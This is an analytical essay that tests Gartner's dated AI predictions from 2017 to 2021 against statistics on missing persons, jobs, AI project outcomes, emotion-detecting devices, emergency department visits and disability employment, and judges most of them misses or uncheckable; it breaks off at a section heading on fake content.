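# Gartner's AI predictions of 2017 to 2021 and how they turned out

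## What Gartner's dated predictions say and how to check one

Gartner is an American company that sells guidance on technology and management to large organisations. Its customers are chief executives and the heads of departments such as IT, finance, marketing and human resources. They pay for written research, conferences and access to Gartner's specialists, who number more than 2,000 according to its *Research & Advisory Overview*. Each year Gartner also publishes predictions with a date and usually a number. One of the best known, from 2017, was that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 while eliminating 1.8 million.

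Gartner's full research requires a subscription, but the company publishes many of its predictions in free press releases. Each prediction is a single sentence with a percentage and a year, so journalists and software vendors can easily quote it. A company that sells chatbots, for example, could support its sales presentation with a forecast that most enterprises will soon spend more on chatbots than on mobile apps. Gartner uses the same format in its own presentations. In one bullet point of a slide deck, Gartner (2022) predicted that 95 percent of decisions then using data would be at least partly automated by 2025.

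### Where the predictions appear

Gartner publishes dated predictions in two products. The first is a list of ten strategic predictions that it presents each October at Gartner Symposium/ITxpo, its conference series for chief information officers (CIOs) and other executives. Gartner (2018) expected more than 25,000 of these executives at that season's events. Daryl Plummer, a senior Gartner analyst, was the spokesman for every list from 2016 to 2021. The press release gives a paragraph or two of reasoning for each prediction, and clients get a longer report.

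The second product is the Predicts series, client reports that each cover one subject, such as data and analytics, and contain several dated predictions. Gartner also releases some of these predictions to the press. Some famous forecasts, including the one that 85 percent of AI projects would deliver erroneous results, do not appear in any of the October lists.

Readers often confuse Gartner's dated predictions with its other publications. The Top Strategic Technology Trends also come out each autumn, but they name technologies that Gartner thinks its clients should plan for, without committing to a result. The Hype Cycle chart places technologies on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to routine use, and gives a broad range of years for how long each will take to reach routine use. Entries in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Strategy and Strategic Planning Technologies, 2025* (2025)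 consist of a definition, the business impact, drivers, obstacles and recommendations. Market-size forecasts estimate future spending or shipments, and Gartner revises them as new data come in.

In the release for the 2016 list, Gartner (2016) quoted Plummer calling the October predictions "a provocative look at what might happen" in important areas of technology, but nearly all the items use "will" rather than "might". None of the six October releases from 2016 to 2021 attaches a probability to any item, so a client cannot tell whether Gartner thought an outcome nearly certain or only worth considering. The word "provocative" is a weak defence when an item fails, because the same release describes Gartner's work as "actionable, objective insight", and a prediction meant only to provoke would not need a percentage and a deadline. It seems fair to test the predictions as Gartner worded them.

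### The AI items from 2017 to 2021

Eight of the fifty predictions in the five lists name AI in the headline sentence. Two come from Gartner (2017), three from the 2018 list and three from Gartner (2019). Five more could count as AI predictions if read broadly, including two from Gartner (2020) and one from Gartner (2021).

| List | Prediction, shortened | Deadline | AI in headline |
|---|---|---|---|
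| 2017 | AI creates fake content faster than AI can detect it | 2020 | Yes |
| 2017 | AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million | 2020 | Yes |
| 2017 | Over half of enterprises spend more on bots and chatbots than on mobile apps | 2021 | No |
| 2018 | 80 percent of AI projects remain "alchemy" that few people can practise | 2020 | Yes |
| 2018 | 80 percent fewer missing people in mature markets | 2023 | Yes |
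| 2018 | 20 million fewer US emergency department visits, thanks to AI-enhanced virtual care | 2023 | Yes |
| 2019 | Three times as many people with disabilities in work | 2023 | Yes |
| 2019 | Self-regulating bodies oversee AI designers in at least four G7 countries | 2023 | Yes |
| 2019 | Blockchain authenticates up to 30 percent of world news and video, against deepfakes | 2023 | No |
| 2019 | AI that identifies emotions influences over half of online advertisements | 2024 | Yes |
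| 2020 | Employers record and analyse 75 percent of conversations at work | 2025 | No |
| 2020 | Conventional computing hits a "digital wall", forcing a shift to new designs | 2025 | No |
| 2021 | Synthetic data, which AI generates, averts 70 percent of privacy sanctions | 2025 | No |

The 2020 and 2021 lists have no headline that names AI.

### Taking a prediction apart

Most of these predictions have three parts. The outcome clause covers what will happen and by how much. The cause clause, if there is one, contains the reason and usually begins with "due to". The deadline is a year. "By 2023" could mean before 2023 begins or before it ends. The later reading is more generous because it gives Gartner up to twelve more months, and it also suits official statistics, which mostly cover whole years.

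Each prediction then gets one of four verdicts. It is a hit if the outcome clause held by the deadline and evidence supports the cause clause. It is partly right if only some of the outcome came about, or if all of it did but nobody can show that the stated cause was responsible. It is a miss if the outcome clause did not hold by the deadline, even if something similar happened later. It is uncheckable if no existing measurement could settle it. The "alchemy" prediction is uncheckable because no statistical office records which AI projects count as alchemy.

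A prediction fails if its outcome doesn't happen, so the cause Gartner gave needs checking only if the outcome does happen. Emergency visits could fall by 20 million because of virtual care, as Gartner predicted, or because an epidemic kept patients at home. To confirm the prediction, someone would have to show that chronically ill people had enrolled in virtual care and stayed out of hospital because of it.

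### A worked example: missing people

In October 2018 Gartner predicted an "80 percent reduction in missing people in mature markets compared with 2018" by 2023, "due to AI face recognition". It expected families and institutions to choose to have facial images taken of vulnerable people, especially children and the elderly. These images, along with better image libraries and cameras able to filter pictures on the device, would bring about the reduction. Gartner did not expect many dramatic discoveries in crowds. The release gives no baseline count and doesn't list the mature markets, but any sensible list would include the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

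American police enter missing-person reports in an FBI database, the National Crime Information Center. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or NCMEC, a nonprofit group, cites 424,066 entries for children in 2018. For 2023, U.S. Marshals Service's *USMS Recognizes National Missing Children's Day* has 375,304, which is 11.5 percent fewer. (The Marshals call this a decrease of 16,210 from 2022. That looks like a slip, because other figures put 2022 at about 359,000, and entries therefore rose.)

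The prediction is harder to check for adults. Fox 13's *More than 600,000 of Americans go missing every year; most are 'runaways'* (2019) reported 612,846 entries for all ages in 2018. Project Milk Carton's *Missing Children Analysis (2022–2023)*, a weak anonymous source, gives about 563,000 for 2023, which would be a fall of 8 percent. The verdict would be the same without that figure, because children's entries in 2023 alone equalled 61 percent of the 2018 total for all ages. Even if police had entered no adults in 2023, the overall fall would have been 39 percent.

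Canada's police figures cover all ages in both years and come from the National Centre for Missing Persons and Unidentified Remains' *2022 Fast Fact Sheet* and *2023 Fast Fact Sheet*. The United Kingdom's starting figure is the sum of the regional totals in the National Crime Agency's *Statistical Tables for UK Missing Persons Data Report, 2019/2020*. Its end figure is a rounded number from the charity Missing People's *Key information*. British police count from April to March, so the UK comparison is between 2018/19 and 2023/24.

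| Country and measure | 2018 | 2023 | Change | What an 80 percent cut would have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, entries for children | 424,066 | 375,304 | −11.5% | about 84,800 |
| Canada, reports for all ages | 74,192 | 70,168 | −5.4% | about 14,800 |
| United Kingdom, incidents for all ages | about 354,000 | nearly 330,000 | about −7% | about 71,000 |

The Canadian series also shows that a fall in reports is little evidence of what caused it. Reports dropped to about 60,000 in 2021, 19 percent below 2018, and then rose again as the pandemic receded. If Gartner had predicted a 15 percent reduction by 2021, the outcome part of its prediction would have come true in Canada, but because of the pandemic.

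These figures are counts of reports, not of the people who went missing. NCMEC explains that if a child runs away several times in a year, police make a new entry each time. The National Crime Agency separates incidents from individuals, and in 2019/20 police in England and Wales recorded about 326,000 incidents but only about 155,000 individuals. The records are also incomplete. The US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, OJJDP, notes that police must enter missing people under 21 in the FBI database but have no such duty for adults. In Britain, Missing People cites research suggesting that as many as seven in ten missing children never come to police attention. In principle, then, the true number could have fallen much further than the number of reports. But for the prediction to have come true, families and police in all three countries would have had to start reporting a several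 times larger share of cases in the same five years.

A better objection on Gartner's behalf is that even a perfect search tool would barely lower the annual count of missing-person cases. Face recognition might help to find people, but it does not stop children from running away, and a case enters the count however quickly it ends. In Canada in 2023, runaways made up 73 percent of missing children, and police removed 90 percent of children's reports from their system within a week. The number of people still missing on a given day is a more favorable test for Gartner. The FBI database held 85,459 open cases at the end of 2018, so an 80 percent cut would have left about 17,000. Project Milk Carton puts the total at the end of 2022, a year before the deadline, at 97,127. The source is no stronger here than before, but its figure would have to be more than five times too high for the true total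 to be near 17,000.

The prediction missed by a wide margin. Other mature markets could have made up for these three only by cutting their own numbers by well over 80 percent. Japan does not appear to have done so, since missing person reports there rose for three years in a row to 90,144 in 2023, according to the Nippon.com article *Dementia–Related Missing Person Reports Continue to Increase in Japan*.

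Since the predicted outcome did not happen, there is nothing for the predicted cause to explain. Data from Japan do, however, show how searches end for one of the groups Gartner had in mind, elderly people who wander off. Jiji Press' *17,345 Dementia Sufferers Reported Missing in Japan in 2025* (2026) covers the Japanese police's first analysis of what led to the discovery of missing people with dementia. Reports from the public, including local residents and care facilities, accounted for about 47 percent of the leads, and police work such as patrols and questioning for about 17 percent.

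## AI jobs and AI project errors: two famous numbers nobody measured

Police records showed that Gartner's missing-people prediction failed, but nobody keeps comparable records for two of its best-known AI predictions, one about jobs and the other about errors in AI projects.

### What Gartner forecast about jobs

In October 2017 Gartner predicted that AI would become "a positive net job motivator" in 2020, creating 2.3 million jobs that year and eliminating 1.8 million. It expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created through the end of 2019, but said the new jobs in 2020 would make up the deficit. Some industries would lose jobs overall, but healthcare and education would never have a net loss. That December, Gartner (2017) repeated the numbers in a second press release and predicted that the net gain would reach "two million net-new jobs in 2025".

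As worded, the two million could be the gain in 2025 alone or the total since 2020. Gartner named no countries, so the figures are presumably worldwide. It also did not explain what counts as a job created by AI.

Statistical agencies count employed people by industry, occupation and region, but not by whether a job exists because of AI. Suppose a bank installs a chatbot, cuts ten call-centre jobs, hires two engineers to run the system and uses the savings to open a branch with five staff. Whether AI created two jobs or seven depends on what the bank would have done without the chatbot, which the bank may not know.

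The predicted gain was also tiny. *AI set to drive a net increase in jobs by 2030* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer Gartner forecast that 435.5 million employees, "just over 20%" of workers, will have to adapt to changed jobs, which implies a world workforce of about 2.1 billion. A net gain of 500,000 jobs is about 0.024 percent of that, or one job in 4,200, and the share would be smaller on a broader count of world employment. Nobody could have detected a gain of that size in the employment totals for 2020, when the pandemic put tens of millions of people out of work within weeks.

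### The nearest evidence

The closest research on the years before 2020 uses job advertisements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues analysed nearly all online vacancies in the United States from 2010 to 2018, which the data company Burning Glass had collected from about 40,000 company websites and job boards. They counted an advertisement as an AI vacancy if it asked for skills such as machine learning or image recognition. They defined an establishment as one firm's vacancies in one local labour market. For each establishment, they estimated how much of the work AI could do, based on the occupations it was hiring for in 2010–12, and compared this estimate with the change in its hiring by 2016–18. They left out the information and business services sectors because firms there are the main suppliers of AI and the study was about its users.

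Establishments with exposure one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between mining and finance, posted about 15 percent more AI vacancies. More exposed establishments also cut their non-AI hiring and their hiring overall. This result held in every test when the economists used an exposure index based on what AI could already do, but not when they used one based on what machine learning might do in the near future. They could not detect any effect on employment across whole industries or occupations.

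Their model also helps with the question of how AI could add jobs. In its simplest version, the proportional change in a firm's non-AI employment is

exposure × [(ε × ρ − 1) × π − 1]

Exposure is the share of the firm's tasks that AI can take over. The final −1 represents the work people lose to AI. The rest is the extra work created by cheaper production. In that part, π is the cost saving on the automated tasks, ρ is how far the firm passes savings on to customers, and ε is how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 3 percent and the firm passes on its savings in full, AI must cut the cost of the automated tasks by more than half before the firm needs more non-AI workers. Acemoglu and colleagues took the fall in hiring as a sign that AI was mostly replacing tasks and that its productivity gains were modest.

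This fits Gartner's claim that losses would exceed gains through 2019, but only loosely. The data cover one country, stop before 2020 and leave out the firms that sell AI, where many of the new jobs would be. Other studies have found the opposite. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of similar vacancy data for 2010–2019 in which AI raised both wages and the demand for labour. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss another, by Babina and others, in which firms that invested in AI grew faster than firms that did not. They think the results may differ because Babina's team looked at firms that had adopted AI, while their own study looked at firms whose work was suited to it. Specialists with millions of job advertisements disagree about whether the effect was positive or negative, so a worldwide figure given to the nearest 100,000 jobs is hard to take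 seriously.

Gartner's own job-posting data measure demand for AI skills, not AI's effect on total employment. Gartner (2020) counted jobs requiring AI skills that employers in 12 large economies advertised between July 2015 and March 2019. IT departments' demand for AI talent tripled between 2015 and 2019, and other departments together posted more than twice as many AI jobs as IT did. When a company replaces a departing statistician with a machine-learning specialist, this count rises by one even though total employment stays the same.

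Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510. Employers attributed 142,393 of these, or 21 percent, to AI, according to a Chinese-language summary of the firm's figures, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Cuts attributed to AI were 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025.

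The Challenger count can't test the 2017 forecast because the firm only began tracking AI as a separate reason for layoffs in 2023. The later figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give, and some may prefer to credit AI rather than admit to weak sales. The planned layoffs can also take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A count of layoffs also leaves out every job that AI created.

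### Gartner's later jobs forecasts

Gartner has kept forecasting the balance of jobs created and lost, and the date at which it turns positive has moved.

| Published | Gartner's forecast |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Net losses through 2019, then 2.3 million jobs created and 1.8 million eliminated in 2020 |
| December 2017 | Two million net-new jobs in 2025 |
| November 2025 | Neutral effect on global jobs through 2026, more jobs created than destroyed by 2028 |
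| May 2026 | More jobs created than eliminated beginning in 2028 |
| November 2026 | 10.6 million jobs created and 8.9 million eliminated by 2030 |

The last of these came with figures for 2026. Gibson reports that Gartner put the year's AI-related losses at 2.2 million jobs and the gains at 1.6 million, a net loss of 600,000, while executives put off creating another 1.3 million positions. These figures are about the closest anyone comes to a current estimate of AI-created jobs, but they are Gartner's own, so they can't serve as an independent check on its earlier estimates.

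The 2017 forecast of a net gain of 500,000 jobs in 2020 may be consistent with Gartner (2025), which called AI's effect on jobs neutral, if "neutral" only meant that the effect was small. The forecast of two million net-new jobs in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that description, because Gartner now presents a smaller net gain, 1.7 million jobs by 2030, as evidence that AI creates more work than it destroys. The May 2026 wording is even harder to reconcile with the 2017 forecast. If net creation is "beginning in 2028", as Gartner (2026) put it, then it did not begin in 2020, unless AI first added jobs, then removed them and is about to add them again, a reversal Gartner has not described.

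Gartner appears to have moved the turning point from 2020 to 2028. It used the term AI in each forecast, subtracted eliminated jobs from created ones each time, and announced no change of definition. The forecasts may still cover different things, because in 2017 AI mostly meant systems that classify, predict and recommend, and the later forecasts may include only the effects of newer systems that write text and code.

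Gartner's 2017 forecast that education would never see a net loss of jobs conflicts with its present view under almost any definition. In ITPro's *Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'*, the Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin expects more jobs to be lost than gained in education, government, banking and insurance. According to Martins (2026), in *Gartner says AI will create more jobs than it destroys*, the technology sector accounts for 89 percent of the net increase in jobs that Gartner expects by 2030, and Poitevin believes that software and services have already passed the point where AI creates more jobs than it eliminates.

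Neither the 2020 forecast nor its 2025 successor can be checked, so Gartner's change of mind does not prove that the old numbers were wrong. Future checks may be no simpler, because Gartner (2026) also predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 percent of the workers they dismissed and replaced with AI, and it is unclear whether such a job would count as eliminated, created, both or neither.

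### Phil Fersht's criticism

In April 2018, long before the forecast's deadline, the analyst Phil Fersht accused Gartner of reversing itself in Horses for Sources' *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*. Fersht runs HfS Research, a smaller competitor of Gartner, and he used the post to promote his firm's survey of automation. He had an interest in embarrassing Gartner, but readers can check his argument against what Gartner published.

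Fersht recalled two earlier Gartner forecasts. Peter Sondergaard, then Gartner's head of research, had told a Gartner conference that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. Frances Karamouzis, a Gartner analyst, had predicted that "robo-bosses" would supervise more than three million workers by 2018. Now Gartner was forecasting a net gain in jobs, and Fersht could find no example in the December release of how AI would produce it. Gartner's retail analyst, for instance, expected shops to save labour on repetitive work and put some of the savings into training the remaining staff, which Fersht said meant fewer employees. He also asked why companies that became more profitable through automation would hire more people.

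That question is the strongest part of the post. One possible answer, from the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, is that firms hire more if lower costs bring in enough new sales, but Gartner didn't make that case in public. A commenter on the post complained that Gartner hadn't published the assumptions behind the forecast.

Gartner had an answer to the charge of inconsistency. Its analyst Svetlana Sicular argued in the December release that "most calamitous warnings of job losses confuse AI with automation". Automation replaces a worker's task, while augmentation combines human and artificial intelligence so that each makes up for what the other lacks. But Fersht pointed out that Gartner had titled its forecast "The Impact of AI Automation on Jobs".

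The forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because they cover different things. Sondergaard's covered jobs taken over by any machine, with or without AI, and did not allow for new jobs elsewhere. The 2017 figures cover only AI and subtract losses from gains. But a third of 2.1 billion jobs is about 700 million, and Gartner expected AI to eliminate only 1.8 million in 2020. Both forecasts could be right only if technology other than AI took over nearly all of those jobs. Fersht was right that Gartner's message had changed drastically, and Gartner did not explain why.

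Sondergaard's forecast has failed, unless it covers every job that software has changed in some way. Gartner now expects AI to eliminate only about 0.4 percent of jobs by 2030. The robo-boss forecast, which Fersht mocked as an "almighty whopper", is easier to defend. By 2018 ride-hailing companies were using software to assign work to millions of drivers and to act on their ratings, which may or may not count as supervision by a robo-boss, depending on the definition.

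The December 2017 release has a similar problem with the word "rely". Gartner predicted that by 2022 one in five workers with mostly nonroutine tasks would rely on AI to do a job. Its examples were modest, such as software that writes a weekly status report or picks out the five most important emails. If using a sorted inbox counts as relying on AI, the forecast may already have been true when Gartner made it. But one in five looks much too high for 2022 if "rely" means that the worker could not do the job without AI, since ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. Gartner did not define the word in a way that a survey could use, so this prediction cannot be checked either.

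### How "erroneous outcomes" became "failure"

In February 2018 Gartner (2018) predicted that "through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects will deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. The prediction appeared in a press release about lessons from early AI projects, in a passage that advised training employees rather than depending on outside suppliers. Gartner did not explain where the number came from. It can't have come from a long record of finished projects, because only 4 percent of the CIOs in the survey Gartner was announcing had put AI into use.

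The meaning of "erroneous outcomes" is also unclear. If one mistake caused by unrepresentative data is enough to count, the true figure should be close to 100 percent, because nearly every AI system makes such mistakes. If a project's results must be wrong overall, 85 percent would be a remarkably high rate.

Most people who quote the number have avoided this difficulty by changing the claim. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, a book excerpt, mentions numerous articles stating that 85 percent of AI and machine learning projects "fail to deliver", and identifies the Gartner sentence as the likely source. The new version presents a forecast as a finding, replaces wrong results with failed projects, and leaves out bias. It is more useful to people selling help with AI projects, because a project can fail for any reason, including the lack of what they sell.

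The misquotation was still common enough in November 2025 for a project-management blogger to correct it in *Why do AI Projects Fail?* The correction is also slightly wrong, because it gives the causes as bias in the data, "misaligned algorithms, or project team implementation", whereas Gartner blamed bias in the data, the algorithms or the project team.

### What the project surveys measure

Gartner's own surveys count against the popular version. Gartner (2022) reported that on average 54 percent of AI projects made it from pilot to production, compared with 53 percent in its 2019 survey. For the newer figure, Gartner surveyed 699 people in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom in late 2021, all from organisations that had deployed AI or planned to within three years. If failure means that a pilot never goes into regular use, a little under half of the projects failed.

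In a more recent survey, conducted in November and December 2025, Gartner asked 782 leaders in infrastructure and operations, the part of an IT department that keeps servers, networks and support desks running, about the results of their AI use cases. Gartner (2026) reported that 28 percent of the use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20 percent failed outright, and the other 52 percent fell in between. A writer could therefore cite a failure rate of 20 percent or, by counting everything short of full success, 72 percent. Neither figure describes AI projects in general, since the survey covered only one kind of department.

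These surveys are evidence against the misquotation, but they don't test the original prediction. A company can put a biased system into production without noticing the bias, or cancel an accurate one because it costs too much. Gartner's later report on abandoned generative AI projects doesn't test the prediction either, for the same reason. The 2025 survey comes slightly closer to identifying causes, since 38 percent of the leaders named poor data quality or limited data as a direct cause of failure, but data can be incomplete or out of date without being biased.

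If 54 percent of projects reach production and the other 46 percent are abandoned, the prediction requires a high error rate among the systems in use. Even if every abandoned project had delivered erroneous outcomes, 39 of the 54 percent in production would also have had to do so to bring the total to 85 percent. At least 72 percent of the AI systems in regular use would then have been producing wrong results because of bias. This seems unlikely if the errors had to be serious, though the calculation can't rule it out.

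In its 2021 survey, Gartner asked about harm to security, and 41 percent of organisations reported a known AI privacy breach or security incident. A similar question about bias would be a better test of the prediction than the production figures, but it would still count organisations, not projects. Forty percent of the organisations in that survey had thousands of AI models in use, so a company could report a problem because of a single bad model even if the rest worked well. To check the 85 percent figure, someone would have to sample individual projects, compare their results with the right answers and trace the errors to bias.

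The surveys also don't show whether 80 percent of AI projects remained "alchemy", as Gartner predicted, because a project can reach production and still depend on a few specialists whose work nobody else can repeat. In the 2021 survey, 72 percent of executives said they had or could find the AI talent they needed. That suggests the talent wasn't so rare, but it doesn't show how many projects depended on a few specialists.

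## Emotion-aware devices and other predictions that can be compared with the record

In January 2018, Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 personal devices "will know more about an individual's emotional state" than the person's own family. Companies publicly launch, advertise and sometimes withdraw products that detect emotions, so this prediction is easier to check than one about the jobs AI creates, which nobody counts.

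Emotion AI is software that infers what people feel from outward signs. A typical system takes a camera image or a voice recording, measures features such as the position of the eyebrows or the pitch of the voice, and compares them with examples that people have labelled "happy" or "angry". Other systems use heartbeat, gaze, gait or skin moisture. The result is always a guess, since people may frown because they are angry, concentrating or squinting in bright sunlight.

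### The comparison with families

Gartner did not explain what "know more" meant or propose a test, so the prediction cannot be checked. A researcher could ask volunteers several times a day how they felt and compare their answers with the guesses of a device and a relative, but the result would depend on which relative took part and what counted as knowledge. For example, a husband may miss a moment of irritation that a wristband detects, yet know that his wife has been grieving for months.

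Others still repeated it. Kleber quoted it in *Three Ways AI Is Getting More Emotional*, next to a study from an Ohio university whose researchers claimed that their algorithm detected emotions better than people do. Even if they were right, recognising an expression in a laboratory is a much narrower skill than knowing how a family member feels.

### Emotion detection in devices by 2022

The prediction implies a weaker claim, that emotion detection would be common in personal devices by the end of 2022. Gartner gave no adoption figure in the January release, but TahawulTech's *13 surprising uses for emotion AI* reports a Gartner forecast that 10 percent of personal devices would have emotion AI by 2022, on the device or through a cloud service, up from less than 1 percent in 2018. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that people's devices would know more about their feelings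 than their families did, because it left nine in ten devices without emotion AI.

It is also unclear which devices belong in the 10 percent. Nearly every smartphone can run an app that sends a recording to a cloud service, so nearly all of them qualify on a loose reading. A stricter reading includes only devices sold with the feature, and the events of 2022 and 2023 suggest that such devices were rare and that large companies were losing interest in the feature.

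In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop inferring emotions in Azure Face, a cloud service that other companies build into their products. It closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of linking facial expressions to feelings across regions and groups of people in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The decision matters for personal devices because Gartner had also predicted, in the January 2018 release, that 60 percent of device makers would use other companies' cloud AI services by 2020.

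Microsoft kept the feature for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that the withdrawal applied only to the Azure Face services.

Amazon came closer to what Gartner had described. Its Halo Band, a $99 wristband unveiled in August 2020, had microphones that captured the wearer's voice. According to MedTech Dive, software described the voice's tone with words such as "opinionated" and "dismissive". Amazon left the microphones out of the next model in 2021, although Mozilla's *Amazon Halo View* (2022) notes that tone analysis was still available through the phone app. In April 2023 Amazon announced that it would discontinue the Halo line, and the devices stopped working that August.

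Amazon's Halo shows that a large company could sell emotion detection to consumers before Gartner's deadline. It is weaker evidence that consumers rejected the feature. Amazon was cutting 27,000 jobs that year and had entered a crowded market late, so it might have dropped the wristband whatever people thought of the voice feature.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned companies in October 2022 about emotion analysis and similar products. "They may not work yet, or indeed ever," its deputy commissioner said in *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), adding that the office had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements. Nobody published a count of devices with emotion AI, so Gartner's 10 percent figure remains untested, but the prediction that such devices would be common by the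 end of 2022 looks wrong.

### Was Gartner early rather than wrong?

Gartner's prediction fits today's chatbots and wearables better than it fit the products of 2022. When someone tells a chatbot about a fear they have hidden from their parents, the software has information about that fear that the family lacks. But the chatbot gets this information mostly from the user's own words, whereas Gartner expected devices to infer emotions from faces, voices and behaviour.

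Wearables use body signals, but many estimate stress rather than emotion. A raised heart rate can come from fear, joy or caffeine. In 2023 Apple took a simpler approach by adding a phone and watch feature for users to record how they feel.

European law now treats the two routes differently. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety purposes, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not from written text. Emotion recognition elsewhere, including in a consumer's wristband, remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk.

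The ban came more than two years after Gartner's deadline, so it can't explain why the devices were rare in 2022. But it does make it harder for such devices to spread in Europe than for chatbots that people type their feelings into.

### Emotions and online advertising

In October 2019 Gartner predicted that by 2024 "AI identification of emotions" would influence more than half of the online advertisements people see. "Influence" is a broad term. Market researchers have long used emotion AI to study how viewers react to commercials. If an advertiser uses such a test to choose between two versions of an advertisement, emotion AI has influenced the result, but nobody counts how often this happens.

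Gartner, though, had the more ambitious idea of going beyond clicks and browsing history to how customers feel "in a specific purchasing moment", and it named computer vision as a key technology. To influence over half of online advertisements this way, advertising systems would need live readings of most internet users' faces or voices. Browsers ask for permission before a website can use a camera or microphone, and few people would grant it to get better advertising.

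Gartner's supporting figures were not about emotions. It reported that 87 percent of marketing organisations were pursuing "some level of personalization", which includes putting a customer's name at the top of an email.

By August 2022 Gartner expected slower adoption. It described emotion AI as part of "influence engineering", the automation of techniques that steer people's choices, and expected the practice to become mainstream in five to ten years, between 2027 and 2032 (Gartner, 2022). The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because a few large platforms could bring emotion detection to most advertisements before most companies used it. But there is no sign that they did so by the end of 2024. The earlier prediction is a miss as Gartner described it, though it can't be checked if any influence at all counts.

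### Emergency department visits

Hospital statistics allow a firmer test of another prediction. In October 2018 Gartner predicted that enrolling chronically ill patients in "AI-enhanced virtual care" would reduce visits to US emergency departments by 20 million by 2023. Gartner gave no baseline year, but 2018 is the natural choice.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, estimated annual visits from a sample of hospitals. The 2020 figure below comes from *A Comparison of Emergency Department Visit Data* (Schappert, Alford and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 figure from *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (2023), and the 2022 figure from the CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*.

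| Year | Estimated US emergency department visits |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 130 million |
| 2019 | about 151 million |
| 2020 | 131.3 million |
| 2021 | 140 million |
| 2022 | 155.4 million |

A reduction of 20 million from 2018 would have left about 110 million visits, but the estimate for 2022 was 25 million higher than the one for 2018. These numbers are rough because the CDC sampled only a few hundred hospitals. The standard error for 2022 was 10.3 million, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 135 to 176 million, all of it far above 110 million.

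Visits did fall by nearly 20 million between 2019 and 2020, but because of the pandemic, like missing-person reports in Canada.

The CDC ran this survey for the last time in 2022, so it has no figure for the deadline year. A separate federal database has 142.2 million visits in 2023 (HCUP, 2025). The 13 million difference between that and the CDC's 155.4 million should not be reported as a fall in visits. Schappert and colleagues compared two of the CDC's own surveys for 2020, which gave estimates of 131.3 million and 114.6 million, and the gap was not statistically significant. Switching from one survey to the other would therefore produce most of Gartner's predicted reduction even if the number of visits had not changed.

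The HCUP database would show a fall of 20 million only if its total in the starting year had been about 162 million. Other evidence for 2023 also counts against Gartner's prediction. HFMA's *Hospital ED volumes hike 40% since 2020, according to Moody's report* (2025) reports that emergency visits at the hospitals that the credit-rating agency Moody's covers had passed their 2019 level by 2023.

The prediction counts as a miss. Gartner wrote that visits "will be reduced by 20 million", and a hospital manager who planned for fewer patients on that basis would have been short of staff. Gartner may have meant 20 million fewer visits than there would otherwise have been. National totals can't rule out such a reduction, because virtual care might have prevented visits while other causes added more. But if each enrolled patient avoided one visit a year, 20 million patients would have had to enrol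 and benefit.

### Jobs for people with disabilities

In its October 2019 list, Gartner also predicted that the number of people with disabilities in work would triple by 2023, "due to AI and emerging technologies". In the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19.3 percent of people with a disability had a job in 2019 and 22.5 percent in 2023. The number in work did not triple there. At those rates, tripling would have required about 2.6 times as many people with disabilities in 2023 as in 2019, far more than the country had.

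The prediction was a clear miss, and in the United Kingdom it was close to impossible from the start. More than half of disabled people of working age there already had jobs in 2019, so even full employment would not have doubled the number in work. Tripling it would have required the disabled population to grow enormously.

The American increase was still substantial, and remote work is a more likely cause than AI. The increase came after 2020, when many employers let staff work from home and struggled to fill vacancies. Working from home removes the commute, which is the hardest part of a job for some people with disabilities. Some of the increase may not come from new hiring, because employees who develop a lasting illness and keep working are also counted.

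Most people who worked from home relied on video calls and shared documents, which were already ordinary office tools in 2019 rather than "emerging technologies". Gartner might still claim remote work as one, because its own example was of restaurants testing robot waiters that paralysed employees control from a distance.

### Associations to oversee AI designers

In the same list, Gartner predicted that by 2023 at least four of the G7 countries would have a "self-regulating association for oversight of AI and machine learning designers". Gartner seems to have meant something like a bar association, which sets standards for lawyers and can discipline them. It expected companies to spend more on training and certification, and to pay certified staff higher salaries.

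By the end of 2023 no G7 country had a body with that kind of authority over AI designers. Such a body would be hard to overlook, since designers would have had to join it or at least seek its certificate. The closest was perhaps the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to share safety practices. It is a single industry group whose members are companies, and it does not license individuals. Some trade associations also have voluntary codes of conduct, but publishing a code does not amount to overseeing the people who design the systems.

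Gartner was right that public concern would lead to pressure for rules, but its prediction of self-regulation was wrong. In three of the G7 countries (France, Germany and Italy), the main response was the EU's AI Act, which is government regulation.

### Fake content and its detection

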